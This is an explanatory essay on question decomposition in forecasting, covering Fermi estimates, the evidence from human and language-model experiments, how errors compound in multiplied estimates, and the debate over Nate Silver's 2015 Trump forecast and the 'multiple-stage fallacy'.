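# Breaking hard forecasting questions into smaller ones: the second commandment of Superforecasting

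## What does the advice say, and how do you follow it?

Decomposition means splitting a hard question into parts, estimating each part, and combining the estimates into an answer. The alternative is a direct estimate, a single figure for the whole question made without splitting it. Many forecasters know the advice from *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, which closes with "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters". The second commandment is to "break seemingly intractable problems into tractable sub-problems".

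The book grew out of a series of forecasting tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to find better ways of forecasting world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate probabilities for more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team won every year by a wide margin. The team called the top 2% of its forecasters each year "superforecasters".

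IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being Syria's president at the end of 2016 would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if Assad stayed and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if Assad fell. IARPA's version also adds the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles these scores to 0.32 and 0.72. Mellers and colleagues define the score with the doubling but print 0.16 and 0.36 for this example, so anyone comparing scores between papers should check the scale. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 without the doubling and 0.5 with it, by the formulas in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*.

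Under the second commandment, the forecaster should separate the knowable parts of a problem from the unknowable ones, state and examine the assumptions, and then make a best guess for every part, including the unknowable ones. The version on the website of Good Judgment, the company Tetlock co-founded after the tournaments, includes the phrase "Flush ignorance into the open". Tetlock and Gardner's reason for this advice is that a forecaster discovers a mistake sooner in a number than in a vague phrase. The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 is a standard example of how vague phrases can mislead. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean rather better odds.

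The last of the book's eleven commandments is "Don't treat commandments as commandments." Tetlock and Gardner quote the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who held that no one can set binding rules because no two cases are exactly alike. So they offer splitting questions as a guideline and leave forecasters to judge which questions it will help with.

### Piano tuners and girlfriends

The physicist Enrico Fermi used to ask students how many piano tuners there were in Chicago. Multiplying guesses for the components of an unknown quantity gives a rough figure now called a Fermi estimate, and Tetlock and Gardner call the practice "Fermi-izing" in their book. In *Upgrading Your Vision*, a magazine excerpt from the book, they work through an answer adapted from the psychologist Daniel Levitin. The answer depends on four facts: how many pianos the city has, how often a piano needs tuning,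 how long a tuning takes, and how many hours a tuner works in a year. They don't know any of the four, so they break the problem down further.

Los Angeles, they think, has about 4 million people, and Chicago is the next city down. They are 90% sure that Chicago has between 1.5 and 3.5 million people and take the midpoint, 2.5 million. Perhaps one person in a hundred owns a piano. Schools, concert halls and bars might own as many again, which makes two pianos for every hundred people, or 50,000 pianos. Each needs tuning once a year, at two hours a time. A tuner works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, 2,000 hours in all, but loses a fifth of that to travel and has 1,600 left. Hence:

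2,500,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 2 ÷ 1,600 = 62.5 tuners

Levitin found 83 listings in the Chicago yellow pages, many of them duplicates, so the answer of 63 looks close. One success with a famous puzzle illustrates the method but is not much evidence that it works. The exercise does show where the uncertainty comes from. The population range alone moves the answer between about 38 and 88 tuners, but anyone with an almanac can look up the population in a minute. Tetlock and Gardner admit that the share of people who own a piano is mostly a "black-box guess", and doubling that share doubles the estimated number of tuners, so a forecaster with an hour to spare would do well to research piano ownership.

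In *Of Enrico Fermi and dick jokes*, Gardner describes the same procedure as one repeated question. The forecaster asks what information would allow an exact calculation, lists it, and then asks the same about each item on the list until they can only guess. Gardner says this should help because a direct estimate comes from a jumble of facts, beliefs and biases, and laying these out one by one gives a person the chance to correct them.

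The appendix to *Superforecasting* has a second worked example, in which Peter Backus, a single man in London, wanted to know how many potential girlfriends he had in the city. In the book's account, he starts with six million Londoners and keeps the half who are women, the half of those who are single, the 20% in the right age range, the 26% with a degree, the 5% he finds attractive, the 5% who would find him attractive, and the 10% who would be compatible with him. These factors multiply to 19.5, though the book gives the result as roughly twenty-six women.

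The book's factors multiply to 19.5 women, but it gives the answer as 26, and the original paper explains the difference. Backus, in *Why I don't have a girlfriend*, starts from the United Kingdom's 2007 population of 60,975,000 and takes 51% of it as women and 13% of those as living in London. The factors for age, education and looks reduce this to 10,510 women, and the remaining three (1 in 20, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10) reduce it to 26. Thirteen per cent of the British population is about 7.9 million Londoners, while the book uses six million. The larger city raises the answer by a factor of 1.32 and the extra percentage point of women by 1.02, which together turn 19.5 into 26.3. Tetlock and Gardner apparently rounded the inputs and kept the original output. Backus also makes an error, giving 10,510 people as 0.00017% of the country when the right figure is 0.017%. Both errors can be found with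 a pocket calculator because both calculations list their factors.

Backus modelled his calculation on the Drake equation of 1961, which multiplies astronomical and biological factors to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy could communicate with us. A version of that question appears in the second commandment as one of Fermi's favourites. Frank Drake's answer was 10,000, which nobody can check.

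### From quantities to probabilities

Most tournament questions were about how likely an event was. The book's main example of Fermi-izing such a question concerns Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who died of an unknown illness in November 2004. In July 2012, a Swiss laboratory reported unnaturally high levels of polonium-210, a radioactive poison, on some of his belongings. His widow agreed to an exhumation so that separate Swiss and French teams could test the body. IARPA then asked forecasters whether either team would find elevated levels of polonium in the remains.

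The question is only about a laboratory result, but most people start thinking about whether Israel killed Arafat. In *Superforecasting*, a set of lecture slides, Gardner (2016) calls this swap "attribute substitution". Commoncog, a blog that quotes the book's discussion at length, lists what follows from reading the question literally. Polonium decays quickly, so a "yes" requires that scientists can still detect it eight years after Arafat's death, and the test's error rate matters. A positive finding from either of the two teams is enough, which raises the probability of a "yes".

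The next step is to list the ways polonium could have got into Arafat's remains. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, saw three: Israel poisoned him, Palestinian enemies did, or someone contaminated the remains afterwards to make the death look like a poisoning. Each depends on different conditions. For the first, Israel must have had polonium or been able to get it, wanted Arafat dead badly enough to run a large risk, and had a way to give him the poison. A forecaster can look for evidence for and against each of these conditions, which is hard to do for the broader question of whether Israel poisoned him.

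Superforecasting also calls for a starting figure from outside the case. This would usually be a base rate, meaning how often the same kind of event has happened in comparable cases, but there is no set of exhumed statesmen to count. Tetlock and Gardner reason instead that investigators would not dig up a famous man without some grounds, so the chance is at least 20%, and that overwhelming evidence would have surfaced before the burial, so it is at most 80%. They start from the midpoint, 50%. They used the same method for the population of Chicago, but it seems much weaker here, because both ends of the range are guesses and a person who knew nothing would also have said 50%. The forecast therefore has to depend mostly on the routes.

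### Four ways of combining the parts

These examples, and most others, rest on four pieces of arithmetic. Quantities multiply:

Q = a × b × c

as when 50,000 pianos × 1 tuning a year × 2 hours makes 100,000 hours of work. (Dividing by the hours one tuner works is the same operation.) If the factors are shares, each has to be a share of whatever group the earlier factors have left. Backus's 26% is the proportion of graduates among London women of the right age, and the proportion among all Britons would be the wrong number to use.

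When a total is made up of separate groups, the forecaster estimates each group and adds:

Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

In Chicago, 25,000 pianos in homes and 25,000 in institutions make 50,000. The groups must not overlap, and between them they must cover everything.

An event that needs several things to happen in turn calls for a chain of conditional probabilities. P(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened, and the rule is:

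P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) imagines a forecaster estimating the chance of a Korean war that kills more than 1,000 people. An international incident would have to occur, it would have to grow into total war, and the war would have to kill that many. With invented figures, 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038, or about 4%. The 0.05 is the chance of war once an incident has occurred, which should be higher than the chance of war in general. The review also has the forecaster start from history instead. The Koreas last fought some 50 years earlier, so the chance of war per decade should be no more than about 20%, and perhaps 15% now that the North has fewer allies. If multiplying the steps for the same period gives a very different figure, one of the two estimates needs rechecking.

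Where an event can come about by different routes, the forecaster takes the probability of each route, multiplies it by the chance of the event given that route, and adds up the results:

P(Y) = P(R₁) × P(Y|R₁) + P(R₂) × P(Y|R₂) + …

For the Arafat question, a forecaster might assume, again with invented numbers, a 12% chance that Israel poisoned Arafat with polonium and a 4% chance that a Palestinian rival did, with a 50% chance in either case that the laboratories would still find it. The forecaster might also assume a 4% chance that someone planted polonium later, with a 75% chance of detection because it would have had less time to decay. That leaves an 80% chance that nobody used polonium, in which case there might still be a 5% chance of a positive result through error. The total chance of a positive result is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.15, or 15%. Flack's three routes alone would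 give 11%. The possibilities have to exclude one another and their probabilities have to add up to 100%, but it is easy to leave out the case in which nothing sinister happened.

A real forecast usually combines these operations. The 12% for Israel would itself come from a chain of conditions, namely that Israel had polonium, wanted Arafat dead and could deliver the polonium to him. The detection figures would have to allow for two laboratories testing the same body.

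### How Good Judgment teaches it

Good Judgment Inc., the commercial successor to the tournament team, sells forecasts and training. Its newsletter for 15 July 2025 was about decomposition, and its *Inside a Superforecaster’s Toolbox* summarizes the technique in a three-line tip: break the big question into sub-questions, estimate each one independently, and recombine them. Estimating independently is sound advice if it means judging each part without aiming for a preferred total. But it would be wrong to treat the parts of a chain like the Korean one as unrelated, because every probability in it depends on the steps before it.

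People practice mostly in workshops. According to Good Judgment's brochure *Superforecasting Workshops* (2019), participants split into small teams, each led by a professional superforecaster, and work on questions chosen to show how to use strategies such as Fermi estimates. The company advertises benefits for argument as much as for accuracy. It says that once a team states its key assumptions and puts numbers on them, its members can see disagreements they hadn't noticed. Good Judgment's *Private Workshops* lists the practice session for the half-day and full-day formats but not for the one-to-two-hour lecture. The full-day format adds a session on turning a broad problem into specific forecasting questions.

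Decomposition is hard to find elsewhere in the company's teaching. Good Judgment's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists six skills that its online course develops, including probabilistic reasoning, updating on news and understanding Brier scores, but not splitting questions. The outline of a three-level programme that the company runs with a Canadian partner, Kingbridge Centre, doesn't mention it either. It may well come up under probabilistic reasoning. In *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022) points out that it is easy to practise alone, and recommends questions whose answers are online because the feedback is quick. The method is probably most useful, though, where there is nothing to look up.

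Good Judgment says on its website that the behaviours in the commandments have been "experimentally demonstrated to boost [forecasting] accuracy". The experiment reported in the book tested the commandments' basic concepts together, in an hour-long tutorial that improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

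## Does splitting a question make forecasts more accurate?

The best evidence that splitting helps comes from questions whose answer is a quantity, like the one about piano tuners. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and asked them to estimate ten figures that could be checked in an almanac. They randomly assigned people either to estimate each figure directly or to fill in the parts of a ready-made formula, and collected 1,078 estimates. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate divided by the true answer and the true answer divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of half or twice the true figure scores 2.

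MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with very large numbers that people know little about. Few people have much feel for the difference between ten million and a billion, and a formula can often reach a large number by way of smaller ones. They chose six problems with answers above three million and four with answers in the thousands or below. These are the average error ratios (geometric means), with all figures for the United States unless marked:

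| Quantity | True answer | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Bushels of wheat a year (world) | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
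| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

People who guessed the number of car accidents directly were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who used the formula were wrong by a factor of less than two. For the number of Argentine immigrants, direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of about 5, and estimates made with the formula by a factor of about 47. Splitting the question made estimates more accurate for five of the six large numbers and less accurate for three of the four small ones.

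For the six problems involving large numbers, the median error fell from about 27 to about 8.5, a roughly threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy" because they subtracted the second error ratio from the first for each problem and took the median, 19.78, but a difference between two ratios isn't a fold improvement. The car-accident figure of 1.86 also looks too good. MacGregor and Armstrong also report that a quarter of the people using that formula answered about 1.2 million or less. Those errors alone would push the average above 2, so the 1.86 and the quartile can't both be right. The gain on that problem was probably still very large.

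The formula for Argentine immigrants made estimates worse because its parts were no easier to estimate than the answer. One part was the population of the United States, which people typically misjudged by a factor of about two, and people disagreed about each part as widely as about the answer. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the estimates made with the formula ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. So the size of the answer may matter less than whether the split replaces a hard number with easier ones. In the formula for *TV Guide*, the one large number on which splitting did worse, people also couldn't estimate the parts more accurately than the answer.

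A forecaster who can look things up would avoid some of this trouble. In "Divide and Conquer?" (1993), a study of how splitting affects whole probability distributions, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave their subjects the population figure. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, those subjects also rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. The Oregon volunteers had no chance to give such a rating.

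Splitting helped mostly by getting rid of enormous misses, and it did not make estimates more precise. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of the direct estimates and 9.0% of the decomposed ones came within 10% of the truth. People who used the formulas were a little less overconfident. They expected 32.6% of their answers to be that close, while people who estimated directly expected 38.9%.

MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two older experiments, from 1975 and 1988. Splitting had reduced the error on all nine problems with large, uncertain answers and made no overall difference on the other six. They already knew the old results when they chose how to group the problems, which weakens this evidence, but the new experiment followed much the same pattern with new problems. However, the researchers wrote the formulas for that experiment, whereas a forecaster usually has to work out how to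 split the question as well as estimate the parts.

### What the tournaments tested

Most tournament questions ask for a probability, and the benefit of splitting questions about huge numbers may not carry over to them. A forecaster who says 30% when the right answer is 60% is off by a factor of two. A probability can be off by a factor of 93 only when the event is very rare.

In each of its four tournament years, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters either to a training course that took less than an hour or to a control group (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The trained forecasters had better Brier scores every year, by 6% to 11% according to the paper's abstract, though its main text gives 12% for the second year. This is good evidence that a short course can improve forecasting.

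The course is not evidence about splitting questions. By the third year it taught ten principles, known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, and none of them was splitting a question into parts. Six concern reasoning: using comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting as evidence arrives, using mathematical models, holding post-mortems on past forecasts, and choosing where to spend effort. The other four concern politics: key players, norms, other perspectives and wildcards.

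The team came closest to testing decomposition in the first year, when it gave one group a separate course on scenarios. This group learned to make the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up properly, question assumptions and identify the main causes. Its scores were 11% better than the control group's, compared with 10% better for the group that learned about base rates and biases. The team merged the two courses the next year. Even if part of the scenario course counts as decomposition, nobody can separate its effect from the effect of the rest of the course.

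In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used in each written explanation. There was no box for splitting a question. Chang and colleagues found that comparison classes, the source of base rates, had the clearest link with accuracy. This is only a correlation, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick. For example, those who ticked "post-mortem" did worse, probably because people hold post-mortems after bad forecasts.

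The experiments tested a package of principles together, and splitting questions wasn't one of those listed. Chang and colleagues designed the training to win a tournament and say they didn't set out to isolate the effect of each principle. Good Judgment's claim that experiments have shown the behaviours in the commandments to improve accuracy is therefore too broad, at least for the second commandment.

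Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used the language model GPT-4o to score 55,463 explanations that forecasters wrote in the same tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. One pattern, "Fermi Breakdown", meant that the forecaster divided the problem into sub-problems, solved each and combined the answers. The researchers predicted that it would be associated with better accuracy, but they did not test this because it appeared in fewer than 1% of the explanations and their rules excluded patterns that rare. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% and statistical reasoning in 19%.

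The median explanation was only 35 words long, and forecasters may well have split questions without writing down the parts. So we can't tell from the study whether the people who used the method did better.

### The case that the evidence is weak

In *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the blogger niplav found few other relevant studies and quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who knew of only a few comparisons between split forecasts and a control group. In one, people extending a time series did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately. In another, where several special events had disturbed a series at once, people did better when they estimated each event's effect separately. The reviewers also warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire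 people.

niplav's objection is that breaking up a time series is very different from multiplying probabilities to answer a yes-or-no question. There are also theoretical arguments, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern, that such multiplication makes events look too unlikely. Given both points, niplav judges the evidence to be quite weak. That seems right for tournament questions. It would be too harsh for quantities, since the post doesn't discuss the results of the Oregon experiment.

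One commenter on the post argues that even positive findings are doubtful, because people who have to split a question usually think about it for longer. The extra thought might produce the whole gain, which is a serious problem for any study that doesn't control for time. Chang and colleagues checked this for their training, and found that trained forecasters reported spending no more time than the control group (3.7 hours a week against 4.1). niplav suggests an experiment that holds time constant, in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, choosing at random whether to split it. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

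Another commenter points to sports betting, where the natural way to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup is to combine its chances in each match. This is a fair example of splitting a probability question, but football matches are unusually well suited to it because forecasters can learn from thousands of past matches. A forecaster working on the Arafat question had no comparable record of polonium poisonings.

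### Tests on AI forecasters

AI models make some of these experiments much easier, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without an instruction to split it. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The four models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt contained only the question and a request for a percentage.

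Three of the prompts involved decomposition. Compared with the control, "Fermi Estimate" made the Brier score worse by 0.008 and "Event Decomposition" by 0.007, while "Time Decomposition" improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically reliable. Their standard errors were between 0.005 and 0.006, so the experiment could easily have missed a true effect of 0.01 in either direction. All three prompts pushed forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 percentage points under the control prompt to 16 or 17.

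In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested longer prompts, including one written by superforecasters. With that prompt, the model states its odds, lists two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each statement is true, and then settles on a final figure. The prompt made the Brier score worse by 0.023, the only reliable effect in that study. Its design may be partly responsible, because it leaves out two things needed to combine these forecasts, the probability of each related statement and the odds if that statement is false.

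The most encouraging result comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 then researched and forecast the sub-questions. Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast twice, once from the original research alone and once with the sub-questions and their answers added. With the sub-questions, the Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). When the researchers redrew the sample of questions at random 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the draws.

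That is promising but a little short of the usual standard of proof, and the design allows several explanations. The final forecast drew on extra research as well as the sub-questions, and there was no comparison with an equal amount of extra research on the main question. The agents also researched the sub-questions two days later than the main questions, so they may have found fresher news. Finally, Gemini read the sub-forecasts as background and gave its own figure without having to multiply or add them, which is a much looser procedure than the arithmetic in Tetlock and Gardner's examples.

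Bosse and colleagues also split the Brier score into two components. Calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Refinement, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The whole gain therefore came from calibration. On the full set of 1,499 questions, each model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. If the sub-questions mainly lowered these forecasts, a simple correction for the models' bias towards "yes" might have done as much for less money.

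A difference of 0.009 was not quite conclusive even with 500 questions, which suggests how large a proper test would have to be. niplav's 70 forecasts would be enough only if splitting had a much bigger effect.

### Choosing the right sub-questions

Splitting a question can only help if it picks out the parts that matter, and AI models seem to be poor at predicting which parts their own forecasts will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus about 30 times each. They then compared the forecasts in pairs to extract what they call cruxes, the factual questions on which the two forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

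The predicted cruxes had little in common with the actual ones. The researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing. For the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and an actual one, compared with 39.2% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. For example, the predicted cruxes for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky included free-throw shooting, but one point the model's forecasts actually disagreed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

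Vague cruxes explain some of the basketball result, since the gap shrank by about a third when the researchers asked for more specific ones. Missing information can't explain the result, because the model that named the cruxes had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts. Most of the forecasts came from small, cheap models. A stronger model might do better, although three other model families showed a gap in the same direction.

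A sub-question can also be important without being a crux in this sense. If every forecast makes the same mistaken assumption, there is no disagreement to find, yet correcting the assumption could change the answer completely. But a different test cited by Reber and colleagues, CruxBench, supports a similar conclusion. It scores a sub-question by how much its answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, not far above the 0.007 bits from picking the moment of resolution at random.

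People who forecast with AI models might therefore do better to reverse the usual order by having the model make several complete forecasts first, then researching the points where they differ. We don't yet know whether this improves accuracy, because Reber and colleagues compared lists of cruxes but did not score forecasts made using them.

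## When do errors in the parts cancel, and when do they compound?

Even a forecaster who chooses the right parts will misjudge most of them. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes tend to go in the same direction. For quantities that multiply, logarithms make the rule easy to see, because they turn multiplication into addition. Let εᵢ be the logarithm of the estimate of part i divided by its true value. It is zero for a perfect estimate, positive for one that is too high and negative for one that is too low. The error in the answer, measured the same way, is the sum of the errors in the parts:

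ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The variance of an error measures how widely it scatters around its average. For a sum, it is:

Var(ε) = Var(ε₁) + … + Var(εₙ) + 2 × [the sum of Cov(εᵢ, εⱼ) over all pairs]

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two errors tend to go the same way, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to offset the other.

Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are unrelated, the answer is typically off by a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. If all five errors always go in the same direction, the typical error is a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors raises the typical error to a factor of 8.

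Unrelated errors cancel only in part, so the answer is still less accurate than any one of the factors. For splitting to beat a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of 10, five factors with unrelated errors must each be within a factor of about 2.8, or about 1.6 if their errors all run in the same direction. This fits the failure of the formula for Argentine immigrants in the Oregon experiment.

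Errors in the same direction compound when the factors are multiplied. If a forecaster overestimates each of five factors by 20%, the product is about 2.5 times the true value. Division can help, because overestimating the divisor lowers the answer. In the piano tuner problem, if someone overestimates both the length of a tuning and a tuner's working year by the same proportion, the two errors cancel.

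Errors in the parts matter less when the parts are added than when they are multiplied. Suppose there are 25,000 pianos in homes and 25,000 in institutions, and each estimate is typically off by 10,000, or 40%. If the errors are unrelated, the estimated total is typically off by about 14,000, or 28% of 50,000.

### Small errors and hidden dependence in chains

The probabilities in a chain of events also multiply, but none of them can exceed 1, which limits how far a forecaster can overestimate them. If an event needs six stages and each has a true probability of 0.9 given the ones before, the event has a probability of 0.9⁶ = 0.53. A forecaster who puts each stage at 0.8 gets 0.26, about half the right answer. Overestimates can't do as much harm, since 1 is only 1.11 times 0.9. Random errors are less of a problem than a consistent bias. If the six guesses vary independently around an average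 of 0.9, their product will still average 0.53.

Dependence between the stages can do more damage. Imagine a project with five steps and two possible worlds, equally likely. In the easy world each step has a 0.9 chance of success, and in the hard world each has a 0.1 chance. The forecaster doesn't know which world is the real one, so each step considered alone has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Multiplying five of these gives 3%. But the true probability that all five succeed is:

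0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

That is about 30%, nearly ten times as much. The difference arises because success at one step is evidence that the world is easy. After one success, the probability of the easy world rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of success at the next step rises from 50% to 82%. The correct chain is roughly 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90, which comes to 0.295. A forecaster who took literally Good Judgment's tip to estimate each sub-question independently would get the 3%.

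The forecaster can get this right either by working out each conditional probability or by splitting the question into possible worlds and multiplying the probabilities within each one. The second method is often easier, because most people would not guess that a single success should raise their estimate from 50% to 82%.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", divided the race into six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference website, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each,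 and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, used this forecast in 2016 as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists several stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky thinks people can make almost any event look improbable this way, and he gives three causes.

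One error is failing to update on the earlier stages. A forecaster should estimate the probability of each stage assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining that Trump has won the early contests changes their view of him much less than seeing him win them.

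People also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so not every listed stage has to happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital gives that case as an example, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that no convention fight took place in the sixth. That looks more like dependence, since a big enough win at one stage made success at the next almost certain.

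The remaining cause is that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. With 50% for each stage, four stages give 6%, six give 1.6% and eight give 0.4%, so the number of stages largely determines the answer, and a sceptic who wants a low figure has a reason to list more of them. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to choosing middling probabilities, because they hesitate to say 90% about anything. When they multiply estimates that are too low, they become too confident that the whole outcome won't happen.

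Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from the point when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Prediction markets then gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The market price corresponds to roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. But correcting those two stages alone would have raised the original forecast only from 1.6% to 0.5⁴ × 0.74 = 4.6%. To reach a much higher figure in August 2015, Silver would have needed higher probabilities for the first four stages too. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast at that point might have been reasonable, but objects to the reasoning behind it.

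*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) adds a check that Silver could have made at the time. Seventeen candidates were running, and all of them had to gain attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates. If the same logic gives each a 2% chance, the total is 34%, when it should be 100% because somebody had to win. Equal chances would have been about 6% each, and Trump was leading the polls. This was a strong reason to reconsider the 2%, although Silver could have been consistent if he gave the other candidates better odds at each stage.

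Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam think the main error was ignoring the dependence between stages, as does the statistics teacher Peter Bruce in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*. Winning one stage makes a candidate more likely to win the next, because the same strengths help in each and because of momentum. The stage probabilities alone therefore do little to narrow the answer. With six stages at 50% each, the joint probability is 1.6% if the stages are independent and 50% if passing one guarantees passing the rest.

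### What Silver said later

Silver instead blamed his failure to build a statistical model. In a May 2016 post-mortem quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he called this "a big mistake" and said there were also "a couple of marginal ones." *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he described the early percentages as only "subjective odds" and said he had too little historical data for a model because the modern nomination process dates from 1972. He also noted that one event is weak evidence about the accuracy of a probability, but he still judged his early forecasts overconfident.

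Silver suggested a better starting figure would have been 10% to 12%. A commenter on Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explains the range. Silver counted six or eight earlier candidates comparable to Trump, all of whom had lost. If every possible success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the estimate after no wins in n attempts is 1/(n + 2), which gives 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight. Sam Wang, who ran a rival election-forecasting site at Princeton, thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and doubted that Silver would have revised it if Trump had lost. Wang had followed the polls, which had favoured Trump for months.

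By 2017 Silver was attributing more of his error about Trump to slow updating. In the Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017), he said his team had been "kind of winging it" in the primaries. He thought it was reasonable to doubt Trump in June 2015, but that people should have adjusted faster by November. Morris reports that Silver still gave Trump only 12% or 13% in early January 2016. Even that was higher than the six-stage estimate, which implied about 6% if Trump had passed two stages by then.

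Silver's account and Yudkowsky's are compatible, and neither shows that multiplying the probabilities was the problem. A forecaster with a good model of primaries would have had better conditional probabilities, and one who had thought harder about the conditions would have expected to update quickly.

### Is it a fallacy?

The chain rule holds for any events, so a chain that gives a wrong answer must use wrong probabilities or leave out some of the ways the event could happen. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks whether the fallacy is splitting an event into stages at all or making the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid the method altogether. That would follow only if people can't learn to estimate the probabilities well, and two failures, one of them disputed, are not enough to show that they can't.

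In the disputed estimate, the programmer Jeff Kaufman calculated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people at death in the hope that a later civilization can revive them. Kaufman multiplied the chances of avoiding about thirty things that could go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example".

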